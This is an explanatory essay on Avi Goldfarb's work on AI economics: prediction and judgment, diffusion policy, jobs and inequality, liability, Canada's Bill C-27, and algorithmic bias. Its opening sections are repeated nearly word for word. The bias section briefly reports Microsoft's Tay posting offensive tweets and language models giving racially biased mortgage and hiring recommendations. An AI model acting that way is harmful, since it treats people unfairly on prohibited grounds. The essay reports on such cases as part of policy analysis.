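# Avi Goldfarb on AI regulation, economic policy and experimentation

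## AI as cheap prediction, and the policies that follow

Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. He has written much of his work on artificial intelligence (AI) with two colleagues there, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, including the books *Prediction Machines* and *Power and Prediction*. He is also chief data scientist at the Creative Destruction Lab, a non-profit start-up programme that Agrawal founded. In a disclosure attached to a 2025 working paper by the three economists, he lists consulting clients that include Meta, Microsoft, the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau. He also did expert work for Epic Games, the video-game company, in Australian cases against Google and Apple. He holds investments in several AI start-ups, which would presumably gain from faster adoption of AI. He states that he has no direct conflicts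 of interest.

### Prediction and judgment

The three authors treat recent progress in AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks. Their usual example is diagnosis, in which a doctor uses the symptoms to infer the cause.

Deciding how to act on a prediction is separate from making it. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a dangerous infection, and the treatment has nasty side effects. If missing the infection would be nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, treatment makes sense at any probability above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it makes sense only above 50%. Data on symptoms can't determine how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The authors use "judgment" to mean deciding what matters and how much, so that a prediction can guide an action.

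Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) also adopt this definition and apply it outside medicine, to software that predicts legal liability from the language of a contract or predicts the next word in an office document.

On this view, cheap prediction matters for the whole economy because AI is a general purpose technology, meaning that many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it leads its users to make further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point to a roughly tenfold improvement in image-recognition error rates between 2010 and 2016, and to a sharp rise in machine-learning publications outside computer science.

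Such technologies raise productivity slowly, because users need time and money to develop new products, skills and ways of organising work (for electricity, new factories). Productivity figures from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson suggest that portable power took close to 50 years to show its full effect. If AI follows the same path, we can learn little from weak productivity numbers in the early years, so the claim that AI will eventually raise productivity will also be hard to refute for a long time.

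The 2018 paper explicitly leaves aside artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do whatever people can do. The authors collected forecasts of when such machines would arrive, which ranged from seven years (Ben Goertzel) to between 30 and 70 years (Gary Marcus), with Richard Sutton's median guess at 2040. If such machines were imminent, they wrote, the history of earlier general purpose technologies would probably be a poor guide. The argument from electricity therefore depends on the assumption that AI stays a tool people must build around. The same three authors dropped that assumption in a later model, *Genius on Demand* (2025), where AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run.

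### Two kinds of policy

*Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, by Agrawal and colleagues, circulated as a draft in May 2018 and then became a chapter in volume 19 of *Innovation Policy and the Economy*. It divides policies into two groups.

- Some affect diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, public services and countries. Research support and intellectual property work much as they do for any technology. Privacy, trade and liability rules matter in ways more particular to AI, because AI feeds on data and because many firms may contribute to one product, such as a self-driving car.
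- Others deal with the consequences once AI has spread. These are education, the social safety net and antitrust.

Given this division, if AI widens inequality, that is a reason to strengthen the safety net but not obviously a reason to slow AI down. Agrawal and colleagues lean towards speed. In their reading of the discussion among economists, the worry is that AI, to the extent that it raises productivity, will diffuse "too slowly not too quickly". They cite Jason Furman and Austan Goolsbee, both former White House advisers, in support.

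I think the weak spot in treating diffusion and consequences separately is timing. The approach works well if governments repair the damage about as fast as the technology causes it, but the authors expect adjustment to be slow.

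## AI as cheap prediction, and the policies that follow

Avi Goldfarb is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. He has written much of his work on artificial intelligence (AI), including the books *Prediction Machines* and *Power and Prediction*, with his Rotman colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. He is also chief data scientist at the Creative Destruction Lab, a non-profit programme for start-ups that Agrawal founded. In a disclosure attached to a 2025 working paper by the three, he lists consulting clients that include Meta, Microsoft, the US Federal Trade Commission and Canada's Competition Bureau. He also did expert work for the video-game company Epic Games in Australian cases against Google and Apple. He holds investments in several AI start-ups, which would presumably gain from faster adoption of AI. He states that he has no direct conflicts of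 interest.

### Prediction and judgment

The three authors treat recent progress in AI as a fall in the price of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks. Their usual example is diagnosis, in which a doctor uses a patient's symptoms to infer the cause.

Using a prediction to choose an action also takes what the authors call judgment: deciding what matters and how much. Suppose the prediction is a 20% chance of a dangerous infection, and the treatment has nasty side effects. If missing the infection would be nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, treatment makes sense at any probability above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it makes sense only above 50%. No amount of data on symptoms can establish how much worse one mistake is than the other.

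The definition applies outside medicine as well. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) also adopt it and apply it to software that predicts legal liability from a contract's language, or predicts the next word in an office document.

On this view, cheap prediction matters for the whole economy because AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions by its users. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. In *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) point out that error rates in image recognition fell by an order of magnitude between 2010 and 2016, and that machine-learning publications outside computer science rose sharply.

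Such technologies raise productivity slowly because users need time and money to work out new products, skills and ways of organising work (for electricity, new factories). The authors cite productivity figures from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson which suggest that portable power may have taken close to 50 years to show its effect. If AI follows the same path, its eventual effect will be hard to judge from weak productivity numbers in the early years, so the claim will also be hard to refute for a long time.

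The 2018 paper explicitly leaves aside artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do whatever people can do. The forecasts its three authors collected for the arrival of such machines ranged from seven years (Ben Goertzel) to between 30 and 70 years (Gary Marcus), with Richard Sutton's median guess at 2040. If such machines were imminent, they wrote, the history of earlier general purpose technologies would probably be a poor guide. The comparison with electricity therefore assumes that AI remains a tool people must build around. The same authors relaxed that assumption in *Genius on Demand* (2025), a model in which AI may completely displace routine workers in the long run.

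### Two kinds of policy

The 2018 draft, which later became a chapter in volume 19 of the series *Innovation Policy and the Economy*, divides policies in two.

- Some affect diffusion, the spread of AI through firms, public services and countries. Research support and intellectual property work much as they do for any technology. Privacy, trade and liability rules matter in ways more particular to AI, because AI feeds on data and because many firms may contribute to one product, such as a self-driving car.
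- Others deal with the consequences once AI has spread. These are education, the social safety net and antitrust.

This division means that if AI widens inequality, that is a reason to strengthen the safety net, but not obviously a reason to slow AI down. To the extent that AI raises productivity, Agrawal and colleagues worry that it will diffuse "too slowly not too quickly". They offer this as their view of the discussion among economists, and cite Jason Furman and Austan Goolsbee, both former White House advisers, in support.

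Treating diffusion and consequences separately works well if governments repair the damage about as fast as the technology causes it, but the authors expect adjustment to be slow.

### Trade: when does a race make sense?

If lax privacy rules let firms gather more data and build better AI, one country could loosen its rules to get ahead and its rivals could loosen theirs to catch up. Everyone would end up with less privacy, and no country would have a lasting lead. Earlier research found similar races to loosen labour and environmental standards. Trade agreements could prevent a race in privacy by setting a common standard. They could also cover rules that keep data inside a country or force foreign firms to reveal their source code.

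But Goldfarb and the trade economist Daniel Trefler argued in 2018 that such a race matters only if AI yields country-level rents, meaning profits above the competitive level that stay within national borders. If firms anywhere can enter the business, or the know-how spreads abroad, a country gains very little by giving up its citizens' privacy, because it could have waited and used what others built.

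Agrawal and colleagues give evidence both for and against the view that the profits from AI stay in the country where it is developed. China and France have invested heavily, which suggests that their governments expect large local gains. Many of the world's most valuable companies have also invested heavily. And machine learning improves with data, which favours big firms and big countries. But AI research has spread quickly across the world, commercial applications have often appeared far from where the inventors worked, and thousands of people a year learn to apply the methods with open-source code. The returns to data also diminish. Accuracy improves with roughly the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs about four times the data to halve its error.

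That last point has a limit, as the authors note, because a small technical edge can still be very valuable if a slightly better product wins most of the customers.

They are right to leave the question open, since government spending is evidence of what governments expect, not that the rents exist. But the expectation alone is enough to start a race. The authors conclude that a race is possible in privacy policy, even though the case for local rents remains unclear. They add that strict countries might specialise in other industries, as 19th-century Switzerland, with weak patent protection, specialised in clockmaking skills that rivals could not easily copy.

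### Jobs, inequality and redistribution

On employment, the three authors rely on a framework from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that treats a job as a bundle of tasks. Machines take over some tasks, while growth creates new ones that people still do better than machines. The authors report near consensus among economists that the creation of new tasks eventually outweighs the loss of old ones, but add that this can take "a very long time".

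It is also hard to say what people should train for. Social skills are one candidate, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought machines might be better at those too, since human reactions are fairly predictable and machines don't get grumpy. William Baumol argued that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so many future jobs may be in the sectors that AI improves least.

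In a column for VoxEU, Goldfarb and two co-authors call the question of whether any jobs will be left "the wrong question". They argue that plenty of jobs are horrible, that most people count more leisure as a gain, and that who gets the wealth matters more in the long run. Goldfarb makes the same argument in his own slides for *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*. This dismisses the question about jobs a little too quickly. Most people get their share of the wealth through wages, so the two questions can't be separated until there is some other way of sharing it.

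In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues gave two reasons to expect AI to increase inequality. The first is that AI may favour the educated. They reproduce Furman's estimates that the chance of automation is 83% for occupations paying under $20 an hour, 31% for those paying $20 to $40, and 4% for those paying more. The second is that AI is a form of capital, so its owners may take a larger share of income and workers a smaller one.

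They also considered the opposite possibility, that cheap prediction could lower the pay of top earners, since prediction is the core skill in some very well-paid jobs, including medicine. "While possible, we do not think this is likely," they wrote. They reasoned that skilled workers adapt. Accountants used to spend much of their time adding columns of numbers, and when computers took that over, they learned to do more with the results. Factory workers had a harder time, partly because they had not spent their adult lives learning new skills.

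They mostly report other people's work on remedies. Standard models imply that a tax on robots, which Bill Gates proposed, would reduce investment and make society poorer. Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek found exceptions. A government can tax a factor in fixed supply, such as materials, without distortion, and it can tax capital with little distortion if the supply of capital barely responds to the tax.

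Furman and Goolsbee both criticize universal basic income (a regular cash grant to everyone). Furman argues that it would raise inequality, because existing transfers go mainly to the lower half of earners and a basic income would go to all. Goolsbee adds that it might draw low-wage people out of work, and that rich societies would never let it replace the safety net, because they would not turn people away from hospitals. Furman's objection holds for a basic income that replaces targeted transfers, but a grant on top of them, paid for by progressive taxes, would reduce inequality. The authors suggest conventional alternatives, namely larger transfers, more health spending and more progressive taxation.

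### One worker's automation, another's augmentation

Five years later, the same three authors modeled and named the possibility they had thought unlikely. They were responding to economists who wanted to change the goals of AI researchers.

Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* that technologists, executives and policymakers all have too much incentive to build AI that imitates people. When AI augments workers instead, he argued, they keep the power to insist on a share of what it produces. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue that the historical record contradicts the belief that higher productivity reliably raises wages. They think AI must complement workers, but that its present path mostly replaces them.

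In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply that an engineer's goal is a poor guide to who gains. They adapt a model of Acemoglu's in which output needs two tasks in equal amounts. Only a few workers have the skill for the first task, while anyone can do the second. Without AI, firms hire only the skilled few to do both. Once a machine does the first task, firms can hire everyone else to do the second.

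In a made-up example, one skilled worker and two ordinary ones can each earn 0.8 in self-employment. Before AI, the skilled worker earns up to 1 in the firm. With AI, the machine costs 0.4 per unit of output, and a quarter of output is lost because no single person does the whole job any more. That leaves 0.9 for each of the three, so the skilled worker loses up to 0.1 and the other two gain 0.1 each. If the skilled worker were the only worker, as in Acemoglu's version, adopting the same machine would just cut pay from 1 to 0.9.

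Labour income as a whole rises only from 2.6 to 2.7. The authors emphasize the increase in pay inside the sector, from 1 to 2.7, but the two newcomers were already earning 0.8 each before they joined it. If the seller of the machine raised its price from 0.4 to about 0.47, all three workers would earn 0.8 and labour would be worse off than before. The authors concede that owners of AI may have enough market power to capture the value. This is also Brynjolfsson's best reply, since his argument was already about bargaining power.

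Their examples are suggestive. London taxi drivers used to study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets, and now anyone with a phone can navigate. Taxi drivers' wages fell. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number were driving for Uber there. These figures count drivers and leave out their hours and earnings. In medicine, AI diagnosis could hurt many of America's 760,000 physicians and surgeons while opening better work to 3 million registered nurses, if nurses could use it to diagnose.

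The authors then reverse the argument. Computers and the internet look like augmentation because they did things people could not do, yet they raised inequality because educated workers benefited most. This reply depends on computers clearly counting as augmentation, but the authors also say that computers displaced bookkeepers and clerical workers, and they decline to take a firm stand on which technology belongs in which category. If the categories are that blurry, the history of computing can't show that augmentation is more dangerous than automation.

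Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) examined this distinction in *Technology and Labor Displacement* by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks and linking the results to US earnings records. Exposure to labour-saving technology lowered workers' earnings in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs, while labour-augmenting technology did not have the same effect. This supports Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu but doesn't settle the matter, because Agrawal and colleagues are thinking of outsiders who enter an occupation once its rare skill becomes cheap, and a study of exposed workers can miss them.

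Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, come closer to testing that. They compare two clerical occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%. So automation can let many more people into an occupation, as Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expect, though in this case the occupation's wages fell.

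Some critics of the steering idea go much further than Goldfarb does. ITIF, a Washington think tank, argues in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) that people should judge a technology by its effect on society as a whole, not on a particular firm or worker. Goldfarb and his co-authors accept that taxi drivers and translators lose, and they want engineers to target the skills that now earn unusually high incomes.

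### What the 2025 and 2026 papers change

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, put the two earlier positions in sequence: AI may first narrow the gaps in pay and then widen them. In their model, a worker's wage reflects

V = Γ × (α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s).

Here θ is the quality of the tool, s is the worker's skill at doing the work, and Δ is the value of a success. Γ is how often the worker notices something worth improving, called opportunity judgment. The other kind of judgment is payoff judgment, α, which is knowing what to do with a result, such as which treatment fits a diagnosis.

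The tool enters through θ/s, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost, which narrows the gaps between workers. But Γ, which reflects opportunity judgment, multiplies everything, so people who notice more opportunities get more from the same tool. As the tool improves, this second effect can outweigh the first. Gaps then follow a U-shape, narrowing before they widen, but only if workers differ a lot more in skill than in opportunity judgment. If they differ only in judgment, better tools widen the gaps from the start.

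Most of the evidence the authors review fits the first phase. Newer and weaker call-centre staff gain most from AI suggestions, and so do less experienced programmers. There are exceptions, such as small businesses in Kenya, where AI advice did not help the weakest performers. The later widening is still a forecast, although *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) also finds that inequality falls and then rises as automation improves in many of its cases. The 2023 brief's hopeful scenario may therefore be temporary.

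The 2025 paper also argues that better tools can make full automation less attractive. An automated system needs its judgment specified in advance, whereas a person can adapt, and a better tool makes that adaptability more valuable. This result assumes that the machine's judgment stays fixed as the tool improves. If it improves too, the advantage of keeping a person involved may shrink. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* points out that senior lawyers and radiologists acquired their judgment by working through cases unaided. If AI takes over those cases, it isn't clear how the next generation will acquire theirs.

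*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines how the tasks within a job affect each other. It assumes that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. Suppose a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks and reaches quality 0.5 on each, giving the job an overall quality of 0.25. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other. If that raises the worker's quality to 1, overall quality rises to 0.3 even when the machine reaches only 0.3 on its task, which is worse than the worker did. Automation has made the remaining human work more valuable, and labour income can rise. For the same reason, Gans and Goldfarb argue that the usual indices, which add up how many of a job's tasks AI could do, overstate displacement when tasks are linked in this way.

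"Can rise" is the right strength for the claim. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains that the outcome also depends on whether lower prices bring in enough extra demand, and that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a bleaker possibility. Near full automation, so few jobs can remain for people that total labour income collapses, even while average pay in those jobs holds up or rises.

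Current evidence is not yet enough to decide between these. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June, Rinehart (2026) called the gap between task-level results and economy-wide outcomes the central analytical challenge. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that some studies find no change in hours or wages from AI use. He also reports that use is concentrated among middle- and upper-wage white-collar workers, and that in one survey managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. Experiments that find the largest gains among weaker workers usually give everyone the tool. If in practice it is better-paid workers who use AI, gaps across the economy could widen even while they narrow within each experiment.

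## Liability and bias: judging AI against people or against perfection

A tort is an action that causes harm or loss and makes whoever committed it legally liable. Tort law aims to deter people and companies from injuring others, and to compensate anyone they do injure. It also raises the cost of selling any new product that will sometimes hurt someone, so it affects how fast AI spreads.

Agrawal and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper that companies may all hesitate to invest in a product they supply together if nobody knows which of them will pay after an accident. A self-driving car, for example, may combine one company's sensors, another's telecoms link, a carmaker's body and an AI developer's software. They also argued that a firm that switches to an algorithm may face more discrimination claims even if its decisions become fairer, because a court can examine an algorithm more easily than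 it can examine a manager's mind.

### Does liability put inventors off?

Michael Porter argued in 1990 that liability discourages innovation, at least in the United States, because court cases are hard to predict and payouts can be high. The evidence that Agrawal and colleagues cite is more mixed. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that industries with more potential liability do more product research, probably because liability makes safety research worth paying for, except where the risk is very high. Galasso and Luo (2017) found that lower tort risk reduced innovation in medical devices.

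The laws that Galasso and Luo studied limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, who buy the devices. A doctor who pays less for mistakes has less reason to buy a machine that prevents them. So holding people liable can increase demand for safer machines.

Neither study tests the claim that uncertainty over who will pay discourages investment when a product has many suppliers. The claim is plausible, because firms can insure against a liability they can estimate, and suppliers can divide a known bill among themselves by contract. Both are harder when courts haven't settled who is responsible. But Agrawal and colleagues don't estimate how much investment the uncertainty has prevented. A firm can also avoid the problem by taking charge of the whole product. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 without waiting for a federal liability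 law. It ran the cars itself, so it was the obvious company to sue.

### Bill C-27

The Canadian government tried to assign some of this responsibility in Bill C-27. According to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), the bill had three parts: a Consumer Privacy Protection Act, a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties under that act, and an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

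The AI act covered only the private sector. Firms responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, and publish a plain-language description of what each system was for. Breaking these rules could have cost a company C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The original bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, but the government's amendments listed uses such as hiring, health care, policing and deciding who gets a service. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the amendments with the original text.

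The bill never became law. It reached committee in April 2023 and was still there when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists an AI strategy, a social media bill and a new privacy bill among the measures the government put forward in June 2026, but no successor to the AI act. The privacy bill includes rights against automated decision-making, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

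### What Goldfarb told the committee

Goldfarb testified without his co-authors before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 23 November 2023 (*Evidence*, 2023). He called the bill "a careful attempt" to get the benefits of AI while limiting harm, and said a big worry for Canada is having too little AI. He also commented on privacy, audit costs, copyright and the bill's definition of AI.

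Goldfarb praised the AI act for making a person responsible for every system. He had explained why a year earlier in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*. News stories had described Amazon as automatically firing warehouse workers. Goldfarb thought the stories were largely wrong, but that even if they were true, no machine had made the decision. Someone at headquarters would have stopped trusting the warehouse managers, built a tool to score workers, and set the score below which workers were fired. He thought regulators should first decide who is responsible, then choose between incentives, tort law and criminal law. He left artificial general intelligence aside, as the 2018 paper had.

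He also liked the act's approach to explanation, which was to make firms describe how and why they use a system, but not how it works internally. He had told the Technology Policy Institute that explainability is "largely a fiction". A model may have thousands of parameters, and any explanation of it will name two or three. That's good enough for someone who can't get credit after missing six card payments, but it fails in unusual cases, where people may most want an explanation. For medical AI, he preferred a proposal from Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and professor at Berkeley, to treat it like a new drug and ask for proof that it works in practice. If a decision matters enough, investigators can rerun the algorithm to test for suspected problems such as gender discrimination.

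His main objection was that two clauses seemed to demand perfection. In his reading, the definition of biased output would ban any bias at all. AI systems learn from biased human decisions, so they will almost surely have some bias too. A cautious firm would then keep its human process, even if the AI was less biased and easier to audit. He objected to the clause on physical harm for the same reason. Self-driving cars will almost surely injure people, because vehicles are dangerous, but he wanted the law to allow them if they do much less harm than human drivers. Both objections use the human benchmark, which means judging an AI system against the people it would replace or assist rather than against perfection.

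The bill was milder on bias than Goldfarb made it sound. Its definition, quoted in the Library of Parliament's legislative summary, *Bill C-27*, counted output as biased only if it treated someone worse on a prohibited ground "without justification". Firms had to identify and reduce the risk of biased output, but the act didn't ban it outright, and a firm that could show due diligence had a defence. The government could also define "justification" by regulation, as the text in Austin and colleagues confirms, so it might have been able to add a comparison with people later. But Goldfarb was right that the act treated AI and human decisions differently. An employer who let managers choose by instinct had none of these new duties, although human rights law still applied.

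He had a better case on physical harm. A company would have committed an offence if it released a system "without lawful excuse", knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about whether it would, and the harm then happened. A company with 100,000 self-driving cars on the road knows that some of them will hurt people, however safe each one is, and the act's due diligence defence didn't cover this offence. A court might well have accepted a better safety record than human drivers have as a lawful excuse, but the company would have had to release the cars without being sure of that, and individuals could have faced prison.

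The amendments that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent to the committee five days later changed neither clause. They set separate duties for firms that release an AI model, firms that release a system containing it, and firms that run the system. Each firm would have known what the regulator expected of it, but the amendments did not establish who should compensate a victim.

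Goldfarb does not oppose regulation. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that without legislation, customers won't trust the companies that use their data.

### When full liability blocks a safer car

An invented example helps show when his point about cars holds. Over a given distance, human drivers cause 100 serious injuries and automated cars would cause 40. Each injury costs $1 million, and the two kinds of car otherwise cost the same to build and use.

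Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries, at $1 million each, but pay for only 30 because some victims never sue and some drivers have too little insurance. Buyers who switch to automated cars then save at most $30 million, so they will pay at most $30 million extra for them. If the automated cars would cause 40 injuries and their maker is liable for all of them, it must charge $40 million extra to cover its liability. The maker therefore stays out of the market, and 60 people suffer injuries that the safer cars would have prevented.

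If drivers paid for all 100 injuries, buyers would save up to $100 million by switching. The maker could cover its $40 million and would enter. So full liability blocks the safer car only when the law undercharges people for the harm they do. In this example the maker stays out if drivers pay for less than 40% of it. (If passengers valued their free time at more than $10 million, the car would sell even in the first case.)

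Charging the maker only for harm above the human level would get the car onto the road, but it would also remove the liability incentive to make the car safer. Suppose a $5 million sensor would cut injuries from 40 to 20. Under full liability, the sensor would save the maker $20 million in damages, so the maker would buy it. Under the human benchmark, the maker would owe nothing with or without the sensor, so it would buy the sensor only if customers were willing to pay for the extra safety.

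A government could get the safer car without losing that incentive. It could make human drivers pay for more of the harm they cause, for instance by requiring more insurance. Or it could keep the maker liable for all 40 injuries and pay the maker a fixed amount per mile for the human driving it replaces. Payments totaling more than $10 million would lead the maker to enter the market, and the sensor would still save it $20 million. Goldfarb didn't propose a formula for damages, and his benchmark seems to work better as a test of whether to allow a car at all.

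Britain judges self-driving cars against people. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the principles for approving these cars must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". This also settles which humans to compare them with, a question Goldfarb left open. The choice matters because an average across all drivers includes people who were drunk or half asleep.

The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, has no explicit human benchmark. It covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they do have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A car can injure someone without being defective, so the directive doesn't demand perfection. But a self-driving car could still be found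 defective even if it had a better safety record than human drivers.

The directive does much of what Agrawal and colleagues wanted to solve the problem of many suppliers. The carmaker and the maker of a faulty component can both be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the victim shows that a defect is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Discrimination doesn't count as damage under the directive, so other laws have to deal with biased AI.

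### Are biased algorithms easier to fix than biased people?

The epilogue of *Power and Prediction* (2022), by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, opens with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to post offensive tweets within hours of joining Twitter in 2016. In the passage, which appears in O'Reilly's *AI Bias and Systems*, the three authors write that such stories make businesses reluctant to adopt AI. In their view, the reason is that AI "may be too good at behaving like" people, not that it predicts worse than they do.

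Goldfarb gave his own version of the argument to the Technology Policy Institute two weeks before the book came out. He said there are very good reasons to worry about discrimination by AI in hiring and credit scoring when it is compared with "a perfect benchmark". But he argued that machines discriminate mostly because they copy people, and he doubted that anyone can fix people. He thought machines could do better, "at least assuming they're run by some well-intentioned humans".

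His example was Flint, Michigan, where two professors built a tool to predict which houses had lead water pipes. While the city followed the predictions, about 80% of the pipes it dug up were lead. Residents complained that crews were getting to other people's pipes first, so politicians told the crews to go street by street, and the rate fell to about 20%. Residents went to court, a judge ordered the city to follow the predictions, and the rate rose to about 70%. Because the prediction was separate from the decision, everyone could see how bad the decision to go street by street was.

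Scott Wallsten, his interviewer, pointed out that many decisions don't have such clear outcomes. Digging up a pipe shows whether it is lead, but an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan had already made the case for algorithms in a New York Times article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, which compares two studies. In one, applicants with Black-sounding names got fewer interviews than other applicants with near-identical résumés. In the other, which Obermeyer led and published in 2019, a hospital algorithm gave Black patients less help than equally sick white patients. The algorithm used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. The researchers calculated that correcting the gap would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7%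 to 46.5%, a degree of precision nobody could achieve in correcting thousands of hiring managers.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein make a related legal argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). As the technologist Joi Ito summarises it, discrimination is hard to prove mainly because human decisions are opaque. People can invent reasons afterwards, or may not know they were biased. With an algorithm, investigators can change one input and see whether the answer changes.

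That test can miss a lot of bias, though. The hospital algorithm didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed its output. The researchers had to suspect the spending measure before they could find the bias.

Agrawal and colleagues also cite an even harder case, in which Lambrecht and Tucker ran an advert promoting science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries and set it to reach men and women equally. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Nobody intended this, and the training data wasn't obviously biased. Other advertisers were bidding up the price of reaching women, so an algorithm designed to get the most clicks per dollar saved money by showing the advert to more men. Someone who inspected that algorithm alone might have found nothing wrong with it. A human buyer with the same instructions might also have shown the advert to more men, so the result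 would be acceptable by the human benchmark. The firm might still be liable, since Agrawal and colleagues note that firms face liability for unintended bias too.

Agrawal and colleagues also say that much evidence shows AI predictions are less biased than human ones, and cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018). That study mainly measured how long new hires stayed in their jobs, and found that managers who often overruled a hiring test hired people who left sooner. This is evidence of poor judgment or favouritism, but not of discrimination against a particular group.

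More recent experiments support part of the argument. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's race. The models recommended more rejections and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. The same instruction probably wouldn't work as well on loan officers.

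But Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions stop working in hiring once the prompt includes realistic details, such as the company's name and culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. Editing the model's internal representations of race and gender did work, but an employer who rents a closed model can't do that.

A human reviewer may not help much either. Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. With no advice, or unbiased advice, people chose candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the advice was biased, they followed it up to 90% of the time, which suggests that people pass on an AI's mistakes. The study doesn't show that people are fairer than AI, because the participants knew they were being studied, and experiments with real employers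 have found plenty of human bias.

Those mistakes matter more if everyone uses the same model. In another invented example, ten employers each unfairly reject a fifth of good applicants, independently of each other. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten instead use one model that unfairly rejects a tenth of good applicants, each employer is fairer than before, but one good applicant in ten can't get a job at any of them. Human prejudices overlap, so the real contrast is smaller. If someone finds the error, fixing the shared model fixes it at all ten employers at once, which counts in Goldfarb's favour.

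Judging AI by its average results also raises a moral objection. Someone whom an AI rejects for a job because of race has been wronged, even if the hiring manager it replaced discriminated against twice as many people. Judges often give young defendants lighter sentences, although the young reoffend more, because they think the young are less to blame. A system that predicted reoffending more accurately could still be worse if it ignored blame.

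Finding errors also requires access to a firm's records. Under the AI act in *Bill C-27*, the minister could demand those records and order an audit at the firm's expense, given reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but rejected applicants had no similar power. Applicants who suspect a human manager of bias often have even less evidence, which is part of why firms may feel safer with managers. Regulators could reduce that advantage by sending matched résumés to employers who hire without AI, as researchers already do.

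## Privacy, copyright and competition rules

AI systems learn from data, much of it about people, so privacy law affects what firms can build. "Privacy is not free, but it is valuable," Goldfarb told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in 2023. Complying with privacy rules costs firms money and slows them down, but he thought customers wouldn't trust companies with their data if there were no privacy law.

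Agrawal and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2018. People stay away from firms that might misuse their data if there is too little protection, but firms can't use data to innovate if there is too much. They drew on the economist Catherine Tucker's list of reasons why people struggle to protect themselves. Data is cheap to store, so it can outlast the purpose people gave it for. Firms can also reuse it for something else, and one person's data can reveal facts about others, as a DNA test does about relatives.

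They also argued that if privacy is a fundamental right, people should be willing to give something up for it. So critics of a privacy law need to show how much it makes people give up and how little it protects, not just that it has a downside.

### What privacy rules cost

Goldfarb's best-known evidence on the drawbacks of privacy rules comes from advertising. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), he and Tucker studied a 2002 EU directive that restricted how websites could track visitors. They used survey answers from 3.3 million people, covering 9,596 banner-advert campaigns. People were randomly chosen to see each advert, so he and Tucker could measure its effect by comparing how many people said they would buy the product among those who saw the advert and those who didn't. They then compared how that effect changed in Europe after the directive with how it changed elsewhere.

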